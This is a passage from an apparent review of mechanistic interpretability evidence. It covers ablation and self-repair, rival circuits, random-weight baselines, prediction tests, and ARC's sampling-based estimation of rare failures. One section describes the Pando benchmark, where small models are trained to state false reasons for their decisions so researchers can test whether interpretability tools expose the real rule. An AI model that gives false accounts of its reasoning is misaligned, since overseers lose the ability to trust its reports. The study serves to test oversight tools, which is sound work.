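If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

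Some self-repair involves no backup components. Before producing its output, the model rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this. Another mechanism is erasure, in which later neurons partly cancel what a head wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to the score and the neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects and the score falls by only 0.3.

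Cancellation like this is common in normal runs too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, so the second layer cancels a fifth of the first if the two contributions are equally large. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, even −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. When the researchers changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer's correction changed with it, so ablating a layer also alters the next layer's correction. The pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found there.

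Self-repair can make a component that matters appear to have no effect when it is ablated, because other components compensate for its loss. Rushing and Nanda answer that finding a circuit only requires sorting components into important and unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, and compensation is usually partial, so the important ones still stand out. This argument supports treating a circuit as a list of the main components, but it is weak evidence that any component plays no role, because self-repair varies from token to token and is sometimes complete.

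### Two circuits that pass the same tests

Even with no compensation to worry about, two different explanations can fit one network. Take a network with three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is on or off. It should answer yes if a is on and at least one of b and c is on as well. It has three neurons with values of 0 or 1:

- P is 1 if a is on.
- Q is 1 if b or c is on.
- R is 1 if at least two of the three inputs are on.

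The network answers yes when 2P + Q + R is at least 3.

One researcher finds a circuit made of neurons P and Q and concludes that the network checks for "a, and either b or c". Another finds a circuit made of P and R and concludes that the network checks for "a, and at least two inputs in total". The table shows the full network's score and its score when only one circuit is kept and the third neuron is set to zero.

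| Inputs that are on | P, Q, R | Full network | P and Q only | P and R only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| b or c alone | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| b and c | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| a alone | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| a and b, or a and c | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Each circuit gives the right answer on every input, so each is sufficient. Removing either circuit leaves a score of at most 1, and the network never outputs yes. Neither circuit contains an unnecessary neuron. Both therefore fully pass the tests for sufficiency, remainder and minimality, with either zero or mean ablation.

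But the two explanations differ on what happens inside the network. Forcing P to 1 when only b is on makes the network output yes, but the second explanation predicts no. Removing Q should make the network fail according to the first explanation, but the network works as before.

Resampling exposes the flaws in both circuits. Suppose only a is on. Under the first explanation, R is irrelevant, so a tester may replace its value with the one it has on another input. If that value is 1, the score rises to 3 and the answer wrongly becomes yes. With random inputs this happens in one test out of 16, so the flawed circuit would still score about 94%, and a tester who dismissed the missing 6% as noise would miss the problem.

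Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be labeled as logic gates in 536 ways that matched their activations.

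Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons where swapping values between inputs had the predicted effects. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. This is the more worrying result, because these explanations had to pass intervention tests. The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations.

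It is unclear how this carries over to language models. The number of labeled circuits rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. But it fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, at least up to four, and language models learn a vast number of tasks. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit never narrowed the candidates to one explanation.

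Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. They point to an earlier dispute in which critics warned that patching can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal runs, and defenders answered that they could still use the method's explanations to predict and control behavior. That answer is enough for someone who wants a tool, but not for ambitious interpretability, because explanations that agree on every test so far can predict different results for the next edit, as the two accounts of P, Q and R do.

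### How an algorithm can be made to fit any network

Researchers must know where a network stores a variable before they can swap it between two inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the theory behind these tests and presents it as a common language that would help researchers avoid "just-so" stories about models. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

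The part of the network that matches a variable in the proposed algorithm may be a pattern across many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, with a separate block for each variable. They swap one block between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output when the corresponding variable is swapped. The share of outputs that match is called interchange intervention accuracy.

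Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. Two of their assumptions do most of the work. One is that each layer's activations still identify the input exactly. The other is that, at each layer, some activations would produce any given output. (The remaining conditions are that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.) An unrestricted map can then do the whole job by itself:

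1. It identifies the input from the activations.
2. It runs the algorithm on that input and writes the variables into their blocks.
3. After the swap, it works out what the algorithm would answer for the new combination.
4. It returns activations that make the rest of the network give that answer.

The score is perfect because the algorithm is in the map. It reveals nothing about how the network solves the task.

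Sutter and colleagues showed that a wrong explanation can pass intervention tests in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models, and the task of naming the indirect object of a sentence. The algorithm they tested as an explanation had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complex map between the model's activations and that variable, accuracy on the intervention test was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

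The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but can't look up an input and compute an answer for it. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only after full training, as it should if the test is meaningful.

Restricting the map to linear functions means missing variables that networks seem to encode nonlinearly. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex the map can be before it starts to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. The theorem, however, guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Training may not find it, and in a small network one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with a nonlinear map.

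This objection applies much less to the swap from Texas to California. The swap uses fixed feature directions that Ameisen and colleagues did not train to produce "Sacramento", and adjusting how strongly to add them allows far less freedom than training a map.

### Good scores on random weights

The random Pythia models served as a null model, a case where a sound method should find nothing because there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on normal Pythia models and on several randomized versions. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. Another kept the learned vectors for each token and randomized the rest, and a third was the model before any training.

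A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To test each description, a judge decided whether the feature was really active on certain marked tokens in a text. In the larger models, features from trained and random versions scored about equally well.

Heap and colleagues also included a control that should fail, in which they ran the trained model but gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector. Scores dropped to near chance. The test can therefore detect a lack of structure, but the structure it detects doesn't have to come from training. Even in a model with random weights, the word "Tuesday" always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" and a judge can describe it correctly.

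A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for descriptions isn't evidence of learned computation, and that papers should routinely report the score for a random model too. Because of the difference in later layers, they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

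This control doesn't work for every test. A random model predicts text so badly that replacing its activations can hardly make it worse, so measures such as loss recovered become meaningless. For those tests, a better control is to compare the circuit with randomly chosen components of the same trained model.

### Checklists for reviewers

Specialists know most of these problems well, but no shared procedure requires anyone to check for them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

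Lan and colleagues want researchers to write common guidelines and keep revising them on a public platform, where people could also post replications, failed attempts and small corrections that don't merit a paper. In a hypothetical example, auditors review a study of a model that flags heart attacks. The data, the corrupted prompts and the reproduction all pass review, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", they find that several components reported as important have little effect or the opposite effect, so the study's central claim is no longer supported.

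For claims to have found a minimal circuit, Lan and colleagues offer a ten-point checklist. It asks whether a write-up

- claims a minimal or sparse circuit
- gives evidence that the circuit is sufficient
- gives evidence that it is necessary
- shows that it is small
- tests it on held-out data
- avoids hand-picked cases
- includes causal interventions
- compares it with null baselines
- repeats the search with different random seeds
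- explores ties during pruning

A language model reads the write-up and marks each point. A sample explanation of indirect object identification passed the first eight points and failed the last two.

Those two matter, and the last would have caught the problem with P, Q and R. A search that removes neurons one at a time can drop either Q or R without any loss. Either way, it ends with a perfect two-neuron circuit, so a researcher has to try dropping each one first to find both circuits.

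The tool's obvious weakness is that it checks whether a write-up reports evidence, not whether the evidence is good. Lan and colleagues warn that a passed checklist can create a false sense of rigor. They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by keeping the requirements minimal and open to revision. That seems right for items such as seeds and null baselines, which take little work and don't favor any one theory of how networks work. The platform is harder to argue for, since it depends on researchers doing unpaid checking and has no users yet.

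### What an intervention result needs

How many safeguards a result needs depends on what its authors claim.

To support the claim that a component influences a behavior, researchers should fix the component, the intervention and the measure before the test. They should test on prompts they didn't use to find the component, and report the spread of results as well as the average. The effect should be clearly larger than that of random components of the same size. If they trained a map to locate a variable, the map should either be linear or fail on a model with random weights.

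Researchers who claim that a circuit is how a model does something have to look for rival circuits. They should repeat the search with other seeds and other ways of breaking ties, then find an intervention for which the surviving circuits predict different results. The ablation should match the claim, so a claim about connections should be tested by ablating those connections. The circuit should also hold up under both resample and mean ablation.

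The claim that a component plays no part is the hardest to support, and it matters most for ruling out hidden failures. Ablating the component alone isn't enough, because the rest of the network may compensate. Researchers need to remove it together with its possible backups, hold the rescaling fixed, and measure its direct effect separately. Even then, the result holds only for the inputs they tested.

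## Whether explanations yield new predictions that come true

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to make a novel prediction. A prediction is novel if they did not use its outcome to form the explanation and that outcome would be unlikely if the explanation were false.

How much a success counts depends on how unlikely it would otherwise have been. If $H$ is the explanation and $E$ the predicted outcome, Bayes' rule gives

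$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

Suppose a researcher thinks an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a predicted outcome has a 90% chance of occurring if the explanation is right. If the outcome has an 80% chance of occurring even if the explanation is wrong, observing it raises the explanation's probability from 50% to only 53%. If that 80% chance is instead 10%, the explanation's probability rises to 90%.

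### Predicted, or merely left out

Karl Popper required a scientific theory to predict phenomena that nobody had yet observed, and Imre Lakatos thought only evidence that a theory anticipates should count in its favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that early writers contrasted such predictions with "accommodations", facts already verified when the theory was built.

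Taken strictly, this rule excludes some famous successes. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it. On the usual account, though, Einstein had not built the theory to fit it. Later philosophers therefore accepted known facts as evidence for a theory as long as the theorist had not used them to build it. *Introduction Novel Predictions* (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz) describes John Worrall as perhaps the philosopher most associated with this view. Worrall adds that data used to set a theory's adjustable parts can support those settings without supporting the theory's core.

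Interpretability researchers usually rely on the looser rule. They choose a feature using some prompts and test it on others they set aside. This is much better than testing on the same prompts, but readers have to trust that nobody looked at the second set and then revised the explanation. Publicly recording the prediction before the test removes that doubt.

### Does the model recognize the name?

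Language models often hallucinate, or make up facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model has an internal signal for whether it recognizes a name, and that this signal influences whether it answers, declines or makes something up.

They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They scored each SAE feature by the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names on which it was active. Because they wanted a feature that worked for all four types of entity, they chose the one with the highest minimum score across the types. They found a feature for known names in the same way. In the smaller model, the "known" feature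 is active on "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan".

If the explanation is right, a chat model should decline to answer more often when someone asks where Michael Joordan was born. A more specific prediction is that the model should make up answers more often for invented names that happen to activate the "known" feature than for other invented names.

The features might instead track how surprising a token is, which would also predict much of this. "Joordan" is unexpected after "Michael", so the altered name barely distinguishes the two explanations. "20 Angry Men" could be a more useful example. "Men" is still easy to guess after "Angry", so it would be hard to explain a strong "unknown" signal on that last word by surprise.

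Ferrando and colleagues tested the rival by correlating the features with token probabilities in ordinary text. They found correlations of at most 0.067 and called them negligible. That is too quick for the "known" feature in the smaller model. It is active on only 0.6% of tokens, which keeps any correlation small. If we treat it as simply on or off, the gap in average probability between those tokens and the rest is

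$$d=\frac{r}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\frac{0.067}{\sqrt{0.006\times 0.994}}\approx 0.87$$

standard deviations, which is large. The correlation for the "unknown" feature was zero. This counts against the rival, although the researchers also noticed that tokens activating the "unknown" features tend to be somewhat less predictable.

Another test used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The "unknown" feature was active more often in all three models, as expected, but it missed almost half the songs in both Gemma models. Some misses are to be expected because new songs often reuse familiar phrases. Without a rate stated in advance, it is hard to say whether 53% is a success.

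The paper's best novel prediction was that features chosen using a base model's factual answers, without looking at refusals, would control refusals in the chat version. In the smaller Gemma, adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced them slightly, and in one example made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown.

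These interventions were very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation itself. The effects were also weaker elsewhere, and in Llama, adding the "known" feature did not reduce refusals. The explanation also predicted that the "unknown" feature would make later attention heads attend less to the name. When the researchers compared it with ten random features, the effect was significant in nine comparisons for the smaller Gemma and ten for Llama, but in only one for the larger Gemma. The larger Gemma's second-ranked feature then had a significant effect in nine. The researchers report both results, but the second is an accommodation, because it applies the claim to a different feature after the first one failed.

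There is good evidence that a signal influences refusal, at least in the small model. It is less clear that the signal tracks what information the model has learned. Comparing pairs of real and altered names with equally predictable last tokens would test this better than more steering.

### Predicting decisions in Pando

Even a correct explanation may not help anyone predict behavior better than they could by watching the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this with 720 small models whose rules they knew.

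Each model makes yes-or-no decisions from ten fields. In one scenario, it decides whether to buy a car based on fields such as the car's brand, price and color. The right answer is determined by a rule, which is a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A two-field rule might accept new cars under $50,000 and used cars that cost more. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that followed it more than 95% of the time.

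A third of the models learned to give only the decision. Another third also learned to state the true reasons for it. The rest learned to give confident but false reasons, taken from a second rule that shared no fields with the real one.

This design deals with a common confusion. An investigator with an internal tool may seem to succeed when simply asking the model would have worked as well. Let $D$ be the decisions the investigator has seen, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the decision on a new input $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best achievable accuracy satisfies

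$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond everything else available. If the stated reasons already give away the whole rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing.

In the experiment, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus one tool's output on those inputs, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

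| Information beyond the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients estimate how much a small change to each field would shift the model between "yes" and "no". RelP (relevance patching) refines the same idea. Only these two methods reliably did better than the ten decisions alone. RelP gained 4.7 points when models gave no reasons, 6.4 with true reasons and 3.7 with false ones, while plain gradients gained just under three points in each case. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into words, did not reliably help. When models gave true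 reasons, asking the models worked better than any internal tool.

RelP's advantage was larger when fewer decisions were available. With only three decisions, it was about ten points in the two conditions without true reasons. RelP was also much better at finding the right fields than the exact thresholds. For models that gave no reasons, it scored 78.4 on a measure that rewards naming the right fields and penalizes naming wrong ones, compared with 61.6 without a tool.

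The tools' own scores help explain the difference. In the car models, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which field was being scored. For example, the logit lens detected that the text was about price whether or not price mattered to the decision.

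A coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations. Its best method predicted 79.5% of decisions for the models with false reasons, less than a percentage point above RelP.

The size of RelP's gain depends on the baseline. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that generates decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and takes a majority vote. Without using the model's internals, it scored 78.5% on the models with false reasons, essentially the same as RelP. With no reasons it scored 77.1%, which reduces RelP's lead from 4.7 points to 2.6. The comparison favors the program, because it assumes the rule is a decision tree and GPT-5.1 was not told this. But it shows that knowing what kind of rule to expect can improve predictions about as much as access to the model's internals.

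The benchmark is also somewhat unfair to SAEs and circuit tracing. Both methods used features that other researchers had trained on unmodified versions of Gemma. The fine-tuning changed only attention weights, including those that determine which tokens each head attends to, and circuit tracing takes those attention patterns as given. Tools better suited to the fine-tuned models might perform better. For now, the tools that performed best show which inputs matter without explaining how the model combines them, so Pando is stronger evidence for pragmatic methods than for ambitious ones.

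### Rating whole families of methods

In May, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argued that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that repeated runs find the same mechanism. And it should be predictive, specifying what the model will do under new conditions. They rated four families of methods:

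| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to compute concepts that experts chose, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and base its answer on them.

The standards are sensible, but the ratings are hard to use because Lee and colleagues give no rule for assigning them. They cite evidence on SAEs, including a refusal feature that was found when the SAE was trained on chat data but not when it was trained on web text. That supports a low rating for reproducibility, but a "no" seems too harsh when they also cite work that found shared concepts across models.

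The bigger problem is that falsifiability is a property of claims, not tools. The claim about the SAE entity features was falsifiable, since one of its predictions failed in the larger Gemma. Someone who claims that a particular attention pattern causes an answer can test this by changing the pattern. The table's "no" for prediction in concept bottleneck models is also odd, because Lee and colleagues describe experts improving the results by editing those concepts, which requires some idea of what an edit will do. The table also leaves out circuits, although according to the paper, causal and mechanistic work tends to produce more falsifiable hypotheses.

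Their best argument for testing predictions is an example in which a translation model has a neuron that activates for male doctors and makes the model choose the masculine "el". If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either profession or gender, and only the first would suggest bias. Both explanations fit that data perfectly, so the only way to tell them apart is to test what they predict for other people, such as female doctors.

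### Predictions about an internal workspace

A theory from another field can suggest predictions that researchers would be unlikely to make from their data alone. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious and specialized, while a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. People can report this information and reason with it.

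Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models, using their J-lens, which reads activations as words. The result, which they call the J-space, consists of combinations of the lens's word directions, typically no more than 25 at a time. They selected these directions only because the model could put them into words. The theory implies that the model should also use them for silent reasoning, and that routine processing should work without them. By Worrall's rule, these predictions are novel because the researchers did not use them to select the directions.

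In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about the passage. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages. This is a strong result because the continuation should also have switched to French if the J-space were simply where the model stored the language.

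They also tested questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 questions, swapping only the J-space part of the middle concept's representation produced the predicted answer 61% of the time, though that part typically held 10–15% of the representation's variance. Swapping the rest of the representation produced it 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

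A less successful prediction was that, if many processes read the same J-space content, swapping one country for another would change the capital, language and continent alike. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly present. That weakness is a plausible explanation, but the researchers found it after seeing the failures, so it needs a test on new concepts.

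Gurnee and colleagues state several predictions right before the experiments that test them. A finished paper can't show which came first. There is better evidence about the order in a commentary by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, exchanged drafts with the team in May and June, and they mark in italics the results that arrived after their first draft. That draft identified gaps and proposed experiments to fill them:

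- **Sudden entry.** The theory predicts that content enters the workspace all at once. They proposed varying the strength of a stimulus. The team instead blended the input vectors of two country names and found that the model switched sharply from one to the other, starting a little over a third of the way through its layers.
- **Interference.** Holding one concept in mind should make another task harder. Arithmetic got worse, but only moderately.
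- **Capacity.** The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts, against three or four in human working memory. They suspected that many were redundant. Later tests with lists of unrelated words found about six, with one or two at any single layer.

This is the closest the work comes to making a prediction before testing it, and it is only partly convincing. The team changed the first experiment, and the whole activation switched at about the same depth as the J-space, so any network that settles on one meaning might pass the test. Nobody had said beforehand how much interference would count as support. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed adapting a conditioning experiment in which a subject has to link two events across a delay. Preliminary results suggest that removing J-space content impairs prediction over longer gaps but not between neighboring words, as expected from the theory.

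The boldest prediction led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. They report that its behavior also improved in uninterrupted tasks, and that removing the concepts added by training from the J-space largely undid the improvement. Few people would have expected this from the J-lens alone. But training on ethical text might improve behavior even if the model has no workspace, so it would be more informative to compare this model with one trained on the same text in unrelated contexts.

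### Why researchers rarely register predictions

Preregistration means publicly recording a prediction, the test and the criterion for success before running the experiment. It is common in clinical trials, where collecting data is slow and expensive. An interpretability researcher can test a hunch in minutes, revise it and try again, so registering each hunch would take longer than testing it. Registration also proves less when researchers already have access to the model, because nobody can verify that they hadn't run the test beforehand. Failed predictions are also hard to publish.

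Most of this is a good reason not to register exploratory work, but a weaker reason not to register the few experiments on which a paper's main claim depends. Registration would have fixed in advance which feature in the larger Gemma had to affect attention, how many new songs had to activate the "unknown" feature, and how much interference the workspace account required. It would also make surprises more credible. The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes is more persuasive because the researchers expected it to improvise, but the only evidence that they expected this is their own report.

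In practice, researchers could register predictions about an unreleased model, or outsiders could write the predictions and the developer could run the tests, much as happened informally with the J-space. But registering a weak prediction would not make it stronger. A team could register the prediction that a chat model will decline to say where Michael Joordan was born, and be right, but the model might decline just because the name is a surprising string of letters.

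## Whether reading the weights can beat running the model

People can predict how often a model will do something by running it many times and counting, without an explanation of how it works. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses this as the baseline. Under its standard, someone who understands a model should be able to estimate its average behavior from the weights at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

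### What it costs to count rare failures

Suppose a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester runs it on $n$ random inputs. The observed failure rate has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing by $p^2$ gives the relative variance:

$$\frac{p(1-p)/n}{p^2}=\frac{1-p}{np}\approx\frac{1}{np}.$$

For a typical error of 10%, the relative variance has to be 0.01, so $np$ has to be 100, which means the tester needs to see about 100 failures. If the model fails once in a million inputs, that takes 100 million runs. A tester who stopped after a million runs would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

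Knowing how the model works could greatly reduce the computation this takes. In the center's example, a failure requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get a failure rate of $10^{-18}$. Estimating that rate directly to within 10% would take $10^{20}$ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take about 300 million runs, and understanding the conditions could reduce that number further.

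The saving depends on the structural claim being right. If one hidden trigger can set off all three conditions, the real failure rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

The center conjectures that good enough explanations always exist, and calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
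|---|---|
| $M$ | The architecture, meaning the model's design without its weights |
| $\theta$ | The weights |
| $c$ | The context, a random part of the input that stays fixed for one question |
| $x$ | The rest of the input, which varies at random |
| $M_\theta(c,x)$ | The model's output, a single number, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise |
| $\pi$ | The explanation of how the model works |
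| $\varepsilon$ | The error tolerance |
| $\mathbb{G}_M$ | The estimator, a program that uses $\theta$, $\pi$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$ to estimate the average output |

$\mathbb{E}_c$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ are averages over random $c$ and $x$, and $\mathrm{Var}_x$ is the variance over $x$. According to the principle, every architecture $M$ has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and every choice of weights $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every $\varepsilon>0$:

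1. The estimator runs in time $O\!\left(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right)$, where $\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)$ is the time for one run of the model.
2. Its error satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\left(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

Sampling meets the first two conditions with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, for example, the estimator gets the time of about 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as their average. The context prevents a trivial solution, because the explanation could state a single average but is too short to list the averages for every possible context.

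The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives the working rule, which is never to assume that behavior you haven't seen resembles behavior you have. Suppose a model takes 20-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would update only for the 100 inputs it had checked, giving an average of $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, until it had an explanation that covered the others.

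The rule still allows an estimator to run the model. In another of the center's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, an estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

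The center argues that if an estimator does worse than sampling, its explanation must have missed some of the model's structure. This is plausible, but it makes the principle hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failure on structure that nobody has found yet. The principle is also very bold, because it implies that, given the right explanations, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

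Matching sampling would not by itself solve the problem of rare failures, because measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% would still take as much computation as 100 million runs. Although this is not part of the principle, the center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

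An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle requires a procedure that builds the explanation during training, using compute comparable to the training itself.

### An estimate worked by hand

The center's main method is cumulant propagation. It calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running inputs through the network.

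The network has two independent inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$. We want the network's average output.

1. The ReLU of a standard normal variable has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and a variance of $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$. These are the values for both $h_1$ and $h_2$.
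2. The difference $h_1-h_2$ has a mean of 0. Since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent, their variances add up to 0.682.
3. The method now pretends that this difference is normally distributed. The ReLU of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the estimate is $\sqrt{0.682}\times0.399\approx0.329$.

The exact answer is $1/(2\sqrt\pi)\approx0.282$, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error comes from the third step. A quarter of the time both inputs are negative and the difference is exactly zero, which would almost never happen with a normal variable.

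One of two ways to reduce the error is to keep more information about the distribution than its mean and variance. Those are the first two of a series of numbers called cumulants, and the rest measure how far the distribution is from normal. Adding the main correction for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313.

The other is to use a wider network, where each neuron adds up many contributions and the total is closer to normally distributed. If the second layer added the outputs of 100 neurons and subtracted those of 100 others, each with its own input, the simple method would be off by only about 0.05%.

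In real networks, neurons share inputs, so the method also has to track how the neurons vary together. For a layer of $n$ neurons, this takes about $n^2$ numbers for pairs and $n^3$ for triples, so greater accuracy takes more computation.

### Random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They proved that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, their best version reaches a given error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their main experiments used ReLU.

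In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the approximation beat sampling with equal compute by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Each layer adds error to the approximation, but depth doesn't make sampling less accurate.

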